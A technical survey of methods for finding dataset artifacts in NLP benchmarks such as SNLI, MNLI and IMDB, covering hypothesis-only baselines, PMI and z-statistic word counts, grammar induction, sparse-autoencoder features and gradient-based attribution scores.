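# Finding unknown dataset artifacts with label statistics, attribution scores and influence functions

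## Artifacts, shortcuts and how candidates are mined

A dataset artifact is a feature that predicts the label because of how people made the dataset, but would not predict it in the task the dataset is meant to represent. A much-cited example is the word "nobody" in SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which contains pairs of sentences labeled by how the second relates to the first. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that all 52 second sentences containing "Nobody" were labeled "contradiction".

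"Nobody is swimming" follows from "The pool is empty", so the link between "nobody" and contradiction comes from how the sentences were written rather than from English itself. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, by showing crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asking for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. If the caption describes people doing something, a quick way to write a false one is to say that nobody is there. Another is to say that the people are asleep, and "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" are also among the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list for contradiction. The workers had no incentive to think of anything subtler. The instructions may also have caused some of the patterns. They gave "There are animals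 outdoors" as a true caption for "Two dogs are running through a field", and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "animal" and "outdoors" had become signs of a true caption across the dataset.

A model trained on SNLI can learn to associate the word "nobody" with contradiction, do well on SNLI, and fail on sentences from other sources. Such a pattern is easy to check once someone has thought of it. The methods that follow search a dataset, or a model trained on it, for patterns no one has thought of yet.

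### Tasks, datasets and models

In natural language inference (NLI), each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". Two simpler tasks also recur in this report. Sentiment classification sorts texts into positive and negative, and toxicity classification separates abusive comments from the rest. Most of the evidence comes from six datasets.

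- SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs from about 2,500 workers. Each worker wrote one hypothesis per label, so the three labels are almost equally common.
- MNLI, by Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, has 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test examples come from those five and the "mismatched" ones from the other five.
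- HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, is an NLI test set of 30,000 template-made pairs. Half of them break rules of thumb that work on MNLI: "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", although the two share nearly all their words.
- IMDB, which Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each positive or negative.
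- SST-2 is the two-class version of the treebank from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, which has sentiment labels for the phrases of 11,855 sentences.
- CivilComments, from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), has 1.8 million online comments with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which identity groups the comment mentions.

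The model is usually BERT or a close relative such as RoBERTa. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, but researchers already know a good deal about which artifacts they exploit, which makes them convenient for testing a search method. Training them takes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text to predict randomly hidden words from the words on both sides and, in BERT's case, to judge whether two sentences were adjacent in a document. In fine-tuning, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues describe in *BERT* (2018), the user adds a single output layer and continues training on labelled examples. For NLI, the model takes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a separator between them, and the output layer produces a probability for each label.

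Fine-tuning looks for weights θ that make the average error on the *N* training examples small:

(1/*N*) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

This sum does not depend on why a label goes with a text. If using the word "nobody" as a cue lowers the error, training will strengthen the model's reliance on it. Training also puts little pressure on the model to learn the harder rule when an easy one already gives the right answer. An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because its examples came from the same workers following the same instructions.

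### Four terms

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define an artifact precisely in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Let f(x) be 1 if text x has some feature and 0 otherwise. Let D be the distribution the training data came from, and D* the ideal distribution for the task, the one we would sample from with unlimited resources. The feature is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label y in D but not in D*.

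Nobody has a sample of D*. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained experts who carefully label texts drawn from wherever the model will be used. This helps as a thought experiment but provides no numbers, so calling a feature an artifact involves a judgement about the task as well as a statistic.

A *shortcut* is an artifact that a trained model depends on for its predictions. A model may not use every artifact in a dataset, so "nobody" might be a shortcut for one model but not for another. A *legitimate feature* predicts the label because it is part of what the task is about, as "excellent" does in a film review. A *candidate* is a feature that a search method has flagged but no one has checked yet. It may turn out to be a shortcut, an unused artifact, a legitimate feature or a fluke.

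Some features are single words or punctuation marks. Others are patterns that no list of words will contain, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

### The hypothesis-only classifier

The easiest way to check an NLI dataset for artifacts is to train a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so one sentence alone should reveal little about the label. Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched examples and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, compared with about 35% for guessing.

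Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets with a neural classifier and beat the guessing baseline on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, where people were asked to write the hypotheses. Three of the five datasets where people only judged existing pairs showed no gain. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports high hypothesis-only accuracy when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so different models may well produce similar artifacts.

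These results show that the hypotheses contain information about the label, but not what that information is. An accuracy of 67% combines the effects of thousands of words and phrases, and the clue need not be a word at all. In one of the ten datasets, built by replacing words with paraphrases, Poliak and colleagues found few words that gave away the label, and the classifier seemed to rely on bad grammar instead. Some of the information is also legitimate. In another dataset, the classifier had learned that people are sentient and campaigns are not, which is knowledge about the world that a model can reasonably use, even if doing so bypasses the premise.

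It is also unclear what a hypothesis-only score implies about a model that receives both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues took it as strong evidence that such models rely on cues in the hypothesis. They split the test sets into "easy" examples, which a hypothesis-only fastText classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, and ran three leading NLI models on both. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The drop is large, but a model that only reproduced fastText's answers would have scored zero on the hard part, so these models were doing something else as well.

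In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model given both sentences ignores the premise. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then took 300 SNLI examples that a simple or hypothesis-only model had got right, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A full model relying on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer, but accuracy on the edited pairs was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes. It was only 42% for neutral pairs turned into entailments. They call hypothesis-only results "agnostic warning signs", which seems about right.

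In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with a random one, which should make nearly any pair neutral. They then counted how often a model changed an earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time, compared with at least 97% on RTE, another NLI dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, part of the input was highly predictive, but models given the full input still almost always responded to the rest of it. How well part of the input predicted the answer was a poor guide to how a full model used that part.

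### Three questions about a candidate

A candidate is a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the dataset, the trained model depends on it, and it is illegitimate for the task.

A strong correlation between a feature and a label does not establish that the feature is an artifact or that a model relies on it, as figures from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) show. UNMASK is an automated pipeline in which a language model proposes candidates and later stages test them. It measures correlation by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label among texts with the feature divided by the odds among texts without it. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MNLI. The words that the pipeline flagged in SST-2 and IMDB average about 5, but they are sentiment words, which any sentiment model should use. A combined pattern in MNLI, "always" or "every" in the premise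 with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, reaches 10.01, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on it.

Statistics of words and labels measure correlation, while attribution scores and influence functions help assess whether a model depends on a feature. The statistics are computed without a model, so they cannot show what a model does. Attribution scores estimate how much each word of an input contributed to the model's output, and summing them over many inputs identifies words that contribute repeatedly. Influence functions estimate which training examples pushed a prediction one way or the other, and training-feature attribution then picks out the words within those examples. These estimates are all indirect. A counterfactual edit tests dependence more directly by removing the feature from a text without changing the correct label, then checking whether the prediction changes.

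None of this settles legitimacy, which depends on the unobservable D*. Researchers have to rely on human judgement or compare the dataset with data that other people made in another way. Even then the answer can be mixed. "Animal" predicts entailment in SNLI partly because workers often replaced "dog" with a more general word, but a dog is an animal, and a model that unlearned the connection would be worse at the task. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any single example wrong, so the problem is how often a feature appears with each label across the dataset.

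### Searching without a suspect

McCoy and colleagues began by suspecting that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. Knowing which rule to test made it straightforward to count the MNLI training examples that fit the rule (2,158) and those that break it (261), write test pairs on which the rule fails, and predict what a model that followed it would do.

A search for unknown artifacts has no specific prediction to test and must consider many possible features. SNLI contains 37,026 distinct words. Testing each word against three labels takes about 111,000 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about 5,500 false alarms. There are also about 685 million possible word pairs, and sentence length and word order add more features to test.

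Choosing which examples to examine is also hard. Attribution and influence methods explain predictions on particular examples, so they reveal an artifact only if those examples bring it out. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building such a set the biggest challenge for methods of this kind. Researchers who already suspect a particular artifact can write the examples themselves, as McCoy and colleagues did. Otherwise, a search may find nothing because it used the wrong examples. Nobody knows how many artifacts a real dataset contains, so it is also impossible to say what share of them a search has found.

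Researchers can avoid that last problem by planting the patterns themselves. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) plants 351 relationships across 15 tasks, using tables of data rather than text. The best system was an AI agent given only the table and the outcome to explain. About half of its proposals were right, and it found about half of the planted relationships (precision 0.47, recall 0.51). Those tables had 53 to 65 named columns, which text does not have.

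Figures like that 0.47 are hit rates, the share of candidates that pass a check, and they mean little unless the reader knows which check was used. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline produced ten candidates for MNLI, all of which had passed a statistical test on held-out data. Counterfactual edits confirmed nine of the same ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. None of these hit rates measures whether a feature is a legitimate basis for prediction. On CivilComments, all ten of the pipeline's candidates passed the edit test for both models when the edits removed co-occurring features together, but one of the ten was derogatory language, which a toxicity classifier should surely use.

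## Counting which words go with which labels

The simplest way to search for artifacts, which needs no model, is to count how often each word appears with each label and rank the words by how uneven their counts are. The ranking is difficult because it depends on the statistic used. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" is rare and nearly always appears with contradiction, while "to" is very common and only leans towards neutral, so some statistics rank "nobody" higher and others rank "to" higher.

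### Pointwise mutual information

If a word and a label were independent, the share of examples containing both would be the share with the word multiplied by the share with the label. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the actual share divided by that product:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(word) gives log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ], which compares how common the label is among examples with the word to how common it is overall. A PMI of 0 means no association. With three equally common labels, the maximum PMI is log 3 (1.10 in natural logarithms), which a word reaches with a label if it occurs only with that label.

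Rare words reach that maximum too easily. A word that occurs once can only occur with one label, so it scores 1.10, and a plain PMI ranking begins with a long list of such words. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every word-label count before computing PMI. The word that occurred once now has 101 of its 301 occurrences with its label, almost exactly a third, so its PMI falls to 0.007. A word that occurs 300 times, always with the same label, still scores 0.69. This adjustment is called smoothing, and 100 is a large enough constant that in practice a word needs at least a few hundred occurrences to get near the top of the list.

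The five highest-scoring words for contradiction in SNLI are "nobody", "sleeping", "no", "tv" and "cat". For entailment they are "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal", and the neutral list includes "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Most of these words seem to reflect the habits of people writing quickly. "Cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs, "least" comes from replacing an exact number with "at least", and "sad" adds a detail that the photo may or may not support. In MNLI, "because" is associated with neutral hypotheses, presumably because it introduces a cause that is not in the premise.

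The five contradiction words each occur in 0.1% to 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and together they cover at most 6.2%. Across both datasets, the most frequent of the top words occurs in only 8.0% of the examples with its label. The top of a PMI list is therefore only a small sample of the cues available to the hypothesis-only classifier.

Researchers also use PMI to compare ways of collecting data. *IndoNLI* (2021) reports lower top PMI values for Indonesian test examples written by experts than for those written by lay annotators. All three top words in one of the lay lists were negations, compared with one in the expert list. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares several collection methods using about 3,000 training examples from each. Two methods that started from pairs of similar sentences produced data with weaker links between negation and contradiction.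 But those pairs also shared many of their words, which is itself a known artifact, and the lower PMI may just be a side effect of that overlap.

### The z-statistic

There is no particular reason to add 100 rather than 50 or 500. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a standard significance test instead. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ the share expected if there were no association, which is 1/3 in SNLI. Then

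z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far p̂ would stray from p₀ by chance in n draws. It shrinks as n grows, so z reflects both how uneven the word's labels are and how much evidence there is.

To limit false alarms across so many words, Gardner and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. They divided 1% by the 28,000 words in their version of the SNLI vocabulary, which raises the threshold to a z-score of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if at least 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 35.7% is enough.

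If the labels are not balanced, p₀ has to change. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) ran the test on commonsense statements, only about 22% of which were plausible, and set p₀ to each label's share of the dataset. It also ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences. Some minimum is sensible because the formula relies on an approximation that only holds for large n.

The test also assumes that occurrences are independent, but SNLI's workers wrote about 228 hypotheses each on average, so one worker with a favorite word can contribute many occurrences. The z-values are therefore probably somewhat too large.

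### Same counts, different rankings

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels. Word A occurs 30 times, 27 of them with one label. Word B occurs 30,000 times, 12,000 of them with one label.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the label | 90% | 40% |
| PMI | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| PMI after adding 100 to each count | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Local mutual information (times dataset size) | 27 | 2,188 |
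| z-statistic | 6.6 | 24.5 |

PMI ranks A far above B, since log(0.90 / 0.333) is 0.99 and log(0.40 / 0.333) is 0.18. The z-statistic ranks B far above A, although both words pass the threshold of 5. Smoothing changes A's 27 out of 30 to 127 out of 330 but barely changes B's proportion, so B then ranks slightly higher.

Local mutual information is another common remedy for PMI's tendency to favor rare words. It multiplies the PMI by p(word, label), the share of examples that contain both. Both words come from the same dataset, so the table uses counts instead of shares. The score is 27 × 0.99 for A and 12,000 × 0.18 for B, which makes B's score about 80 times higher.

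Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose. Guessing the label from word A is right 90% of the time, but gets only 17 more examples right than chance would. Word B is a poor clue, but guessing from it gets 2,000 more right than chance. Training minimizes the average error over all examples, which gives some reason to expect a model to use words like B, unless the same sentences contain better clues.

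With balanced labels, plain PMI ranks words by p̂ alone, and Gardner and colleagues describe the earlier SNLI analysis as a fixed cut-off on p̂ that ignores frequency. This is a little unfair, because Gururangan and colleagues used smoothing that penalizes rare words heavily. But the criticism does hold for words that occur many thousands of times. The 100s added in smoothing barely change the score of such a word, so if its label share is 36%, it scores at most 0.08 however often it occurs, while its z-statistic keeps growing with frequency.

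The two methods therefore produce different lists for SNLI. The words with the highest z-statistics for neutral are "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment is "there". The example in SNLI's instructions may partly explain these words, since its true caption began "There are" and its neutral one ended "to catch a stick".

### Why larger datasets have more significant words

Gardner and colleagues also offer a simple model of how these imbalances arise. Take a task with two labels, and suppose that in an unbiased sample a certain word goes with each label half the time. A writer thinks of an example at random. If it combines the word with label 0, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Examples that combine the word with label 1 always survive, while those with label 0 survive with probability 1 − r. Among the surviving examples with the word, the share with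 label 1 is therefore

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is a half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 1 when r is 1. "Nobody" in SNLI is close to the last case. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles what human bias produces, not that people write this way.

In this model the label share depends on r, not on the size of the dataset. Collecting more examples from the same writers will not bring the share back to a half, but it will shrink the standard error, so z grows with the square root of n. A word with r = 0.1 has a label share of 52.6% and needs about 9,000 occurrences to reach a z of 5. In a dataset half the size, the same word might go unnoticed. Consistent with this, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words when they repeated their analysis on a random 24% of SNLI.

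The number of significant words is a poor way to compare the quality of two datasets of different sizes. Hiring more writers may reduce artifacts because individual habits partly cancel out, but it won't cancel out habits that all the writers share, such as those that come from the instructions.

Some words are associated with a label by chance rather than because of writers' habits. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, point out that this will happen to many words if the vocabulary is large compared with the dataset. They replaced about 10% of the words in Yelp reviews with near-synonyms chosen to mislead a sentiment classifier. One neural network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. They attribute the drop to accidental correlations, although the experiment might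 have come out much the same if the misleading words reflected reviewers' habits.

A Bonferroni correction keeps most accidental correlations off a researcher's list, but ordinary training has no such correction, so a model may still learn them. More data weakens accidental correlations and makes correlations caused by biased writers easier to detect.

### Probing models with single words

To see whether words with large z-statistics influence trained models, Gardner and colleagues gave the models one word at a time. They used ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE. For each word, they built one input with the word as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and another with the word as the hypothesis and an empty premise. They then averaged the probabilities the model gave the label in question on the two inputs.

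They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which it had the highest z-statistic. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the predicted probability of the label was higher with the first group than with the second, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much training data.

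Gardner and colleagues warn that these single-word inputs are very unnatural, and that a model may treat the same words differently in a real sentence. They used single words because swapping words inside real sentences would have turned most of the sentences into nonsense. The results are also averages over groups of 50 words, so they don't give a hit rate for individual candidates. Words with high z-statistics tend to be common, so some of the difference might come from their frequency rather than their link with the label.

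Some indirect evidence also suggests that slight imbalances do harm. Other researchers had found that models generalize better when trained on "ambiguous" examples, those on which a model's confidence fluctuates during training. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words among SNLI's ambiguous examples than in a random sample of the same size, and the reduction extended to words with only slight imbalances. However, ambiguous examples are unusual in other ways too, which may explain the better generalization.

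### Is every predictive word an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues take the radical position that, in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which all labels are equally likely given any single word, and they consider language understanding to be one because meaning comes from the way words combine. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but it also occurs after "not" and in sarcastic remarks, and a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a system for sorting reviews should use "amazing", but they want to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, and a dataset in which one word is enough to predict the label is a bad test of that.

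Under the earlier definition of an artifact, Gardner and colleagues are choosing an ideal distribution in which every word is balanced across the labels. If they are right, every significant word is an artifact by definition, so apart from flukes, the hit rate for legitimacy is 100% before anyone inspects the words. The sentiment words that Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline flagged in SST-2 and IMDB would all count as artifacts. A candidate could then fail only by being a fluke or by having no effect on the model.

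Gardner and colleagues make an exception themselves. They ran their test on prepositional phrases, where the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". Some pairs of verb and preposition predicted the answer almost perfectly, and Gardner and colleagues say that some of these pairs are not artifacts. For example, "of" hardly ever attaches to the verb "have" in modern English, so anyone who knows English would use that pair to decide. Their claim is strictly about single words, but it is hard to see why a pair can be legitimately informative if a single word never can.

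Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, worked out what it would take for all words to be balanced in a toy language. Every review in this language has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was amazing". For no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment, reviewers would have to like pizza and sushi equally. They would also have to use negation in half of positive reviews and half of negative ones, so that "wasn't disappointing" was as common as "was delicious". Real reviews don't meet these conditions, and a more realistic grammar would add more. Some imbalance is therefore normal in language, even when crowdworkers are careful.

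Eisenstein prefers to ask whether changing a word changes the label. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive reviews. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Relying on "pizza" is riskier because other reviewers may not like pizza, whereas hardly anyone uses "amazing" to mean something bad. A z-statistic cannot distinguish the two cases. It can also miss words that affect the label. If half of all reviews contained a negation, "delicious" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, but the label would still depend on it.

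This causal criterion is also incomplete. Adding "not" to a sentence changes its label, so by that standard "not" is as legitimate as "delicious", yet the link between negation and contradiction was one of the discoveries that first drew attention to artifacts. Eisenstein concludes that people need to know the particular task to decide which correlations are harmful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports part of this, arguing that in language tasks the label does depend on most of the features that researchers call spurious.

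Another objection is that the argument about single words applies equally to phrases. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so single words are perfectly balanced. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words, and then triples. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave the model nothing to learn.

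Rebalancing can create a new artifact well before that point. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that perfect balance would be undesirable, because readers use defaults to fill in the many things texts leave unsaid, for instance that people are happy to receive a gift. But one of their own examples shows the danger of defaults. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence.

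The competency condition makes more sense as a specification for a demanding test set than as a fact about language. It treats "nobody" in SNLI and "excellent" in a film review the same way, but the difference between them is what someone searching a dataset for unknown artifacts most needs to know.

### Phrases, grammar rules and learned features

Counting which words go with which labels also misses patterns such as sentence length and overlap with the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. They also found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

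Counting n-grams (sequences of two or more adjacent words) extends the search beyond single words, and nobody has to guess a pattern first. But the number of possible n-grams grows very quickly with their length, and an n-gram cannot represent a relation between a premise and a hypothesis. In Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, a language model writes the candidate patterns instead.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, learned the patterns from the data. They first fitted a grammar with 96 symbols to the training texts, without using the labels. For pairs of sentences, the grammar produces both from a single tree, whose leaves are pairs such as man/woman, or nothing/tall where the second sentence adds a word. They then parsed every example and scored each subtree by its mutual information with the label:

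I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / ( p(z) p(y) ) ]

Here z indicates whether the subtree is present or absent, and the sum runs over both possibilities and all labels. Each term is a local mutual information, so patterns that are both frequent and predictive score higher. Finally, they grouped the top subtrees by the grammar symbol each came from, which produced short lists of related patterns rather than thousands of separate ones.

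In IMDB, one symbol came to represent ratings, including letter grades and stars. Phrases such as "3/10" occurred in 429 reviews, 96.8% of which were negative. Another symbol represented names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll, which predicted negative reviews 95.5% of the time. In SNLI, 1,235 training pairs replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", and 91.1% of these were contradictions. Of the 1,945 pairs that added an adjective, 72.1% were neutral.

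The grammar does not separate artifacts from legitimate features. If a man is standing in a photo, a caption describing him as sitting is false, so the pair standing/sitting is legitimate evidence of contradiction.

Friedman and colleagues checked whether trained models follow these patterns by comparing their accuracy on examples that fit a pattern and examples that break it. When a verb was replaced with an opposite, BERT was right on 99.4% of the validation pairs that were contradictions and 55.6% of those that were not. The gaps for most other patterns were smaller but in the same direction. The researchers call the trend consistent for all the features, but there was almost no gap for added or deleted words in QQP, a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora. Some of the other gaps are based on few examples. Judging by the training counts, the 55.6% comes from a dozen or so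 pairs. Pairs that break a strong pattern may also be inherently harder to classify.

Friedman and colleagues' edits to SNLI examples are better evidence. They took examples that BERT had classified correctly and inserted a pattern whose usual label would be wrong for the edited example. One premise describes two black dogs splashing on a beach, and the edited hypothesis has the dogs playing with a white ball. The hypothesis doesn't contradict the premise, but edits of this type led BERT to answer "contradiction" in 71.1% of cases. Adding an adjective to a contradiction misled it in 45.6% of cases, and replacing a word with a more general one did so in 21.8%. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several versions of many edits and counted an error if any version misled BERT.

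Stripping the grammatical information from the SNLI patterns and keeping only the words made them match more examples but predict the label less well. The word-only patterns also tended to be worse at predicting where BERT would fail. Parsing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so the method only handled the shorter 80% or so of SNLI pairs. It also assumes that the two sentences in a pair have similar structures.

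More recent work takes its features from language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a numerical representation of a text, such as a vector from inside a model, as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Many entries respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs, and a language model can write a description of each entry.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 features, each with a description, were active in each text. They then computed PMI, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, for pairs of features. They kept pairs with high scores and dissimilar descriptions, which excluded trivial pairs such as "dog" and "pet". The method needs no labels because it finds any two features that occur together. In CivilComments, for example,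 features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. However, there are about 1.9 billion possible pairs, and a person still has to read the top ones to see what they mean.

Jiang and colleagues confirmed one of their findings on a trained model. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the response, because answers to math problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to write this sentence, and also used it in answers to some coding questions, especially if they had several parts and a character in them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different model built on the same base, never wrote it. The researchers traced the sentence to a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the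 data, but could not tell whether Tulu 3's developers intended their model to learn it.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues applied the idea to preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences between responses. They discarded features whose written descriptions did not significantly match what the features responded to, again with a Bonferroni correction. They then estimated how much each remaining feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Across five datasets, 47 features predicted people's choices. Three outside researchers rated 41 of these (87%) as helpful, but the ratings don't show whether a model depends on a feature or whether it should.

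On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the rejected refusals were often appropriate. Movva and colleagues used these votes to train a reward model, which learns to predict which response people prefer. It chose the safe response in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 examples with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model, it chose the safe response in 46.2% of the safety tests and did no worse on other tests.

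That is good evidence that the pattern in the votes affected the model. It is less clear whether the pattern is legitimate, because the voters did dislike refusals, even if a developer would not want a model to learn from that. In another dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, and after reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

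## Attribution scores summed over many examples

Attribution scores come from a trained model rather than from counts in the dataset. Averaging them over many texts gives a ranked list of the words the model seems to rely on.

Attribution scores for even a few texts can reveal unexpected patterns. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trained a model to predict what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. But the model also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, an association that people would be unlikely to think of testing for.

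### Gradients and saturation

A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers. Let x_i be the embedding of token i and f the model's score for a label. The gradient ∇_i f is a list of the same length that gives the rate at which f changes with each number in x_i. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of reducing the gradient to one score per token.

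The gradient norm is the length of the gradient:

s_i = ‖∇_i f‖ = √( Σ_d (∂f/∂x_id)² )

A large norm means that a slight change to the token's embedding would change the output a lot. The norm is never negative, so it does not indicate whether the word counts for or against the label. Some researchers take the mean of the 768 numbers instead, but then positive and negative numbers cancel out.

Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

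s_i = ∇_i f · x_i

In a linear model, where f is a weighted sum of the inputs, this score is exactly the token's contribution to the sum. It can be negative, so it shows whether the token counts for or against the label.

Both scores fail when a feature has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. Something similar can happen in a review with five words of strong praise, if the model's confidence is so high that a slight change to any one of them makes no difference.

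Integrated gradients avoids the problem by comparing the input with a baseline b that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies by the distance:

s_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f( b + α(x − b) ) dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

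In general, the scores for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Gradient times input doesn't guarantee this, and it does particularly badly in models like BERT. These models repeatedly apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that the total score is multiplied by ε / (ε + variance) on its way back through such a step. Because ε is a tiny constant, added to prevent division by zero, almost none of the score is left.

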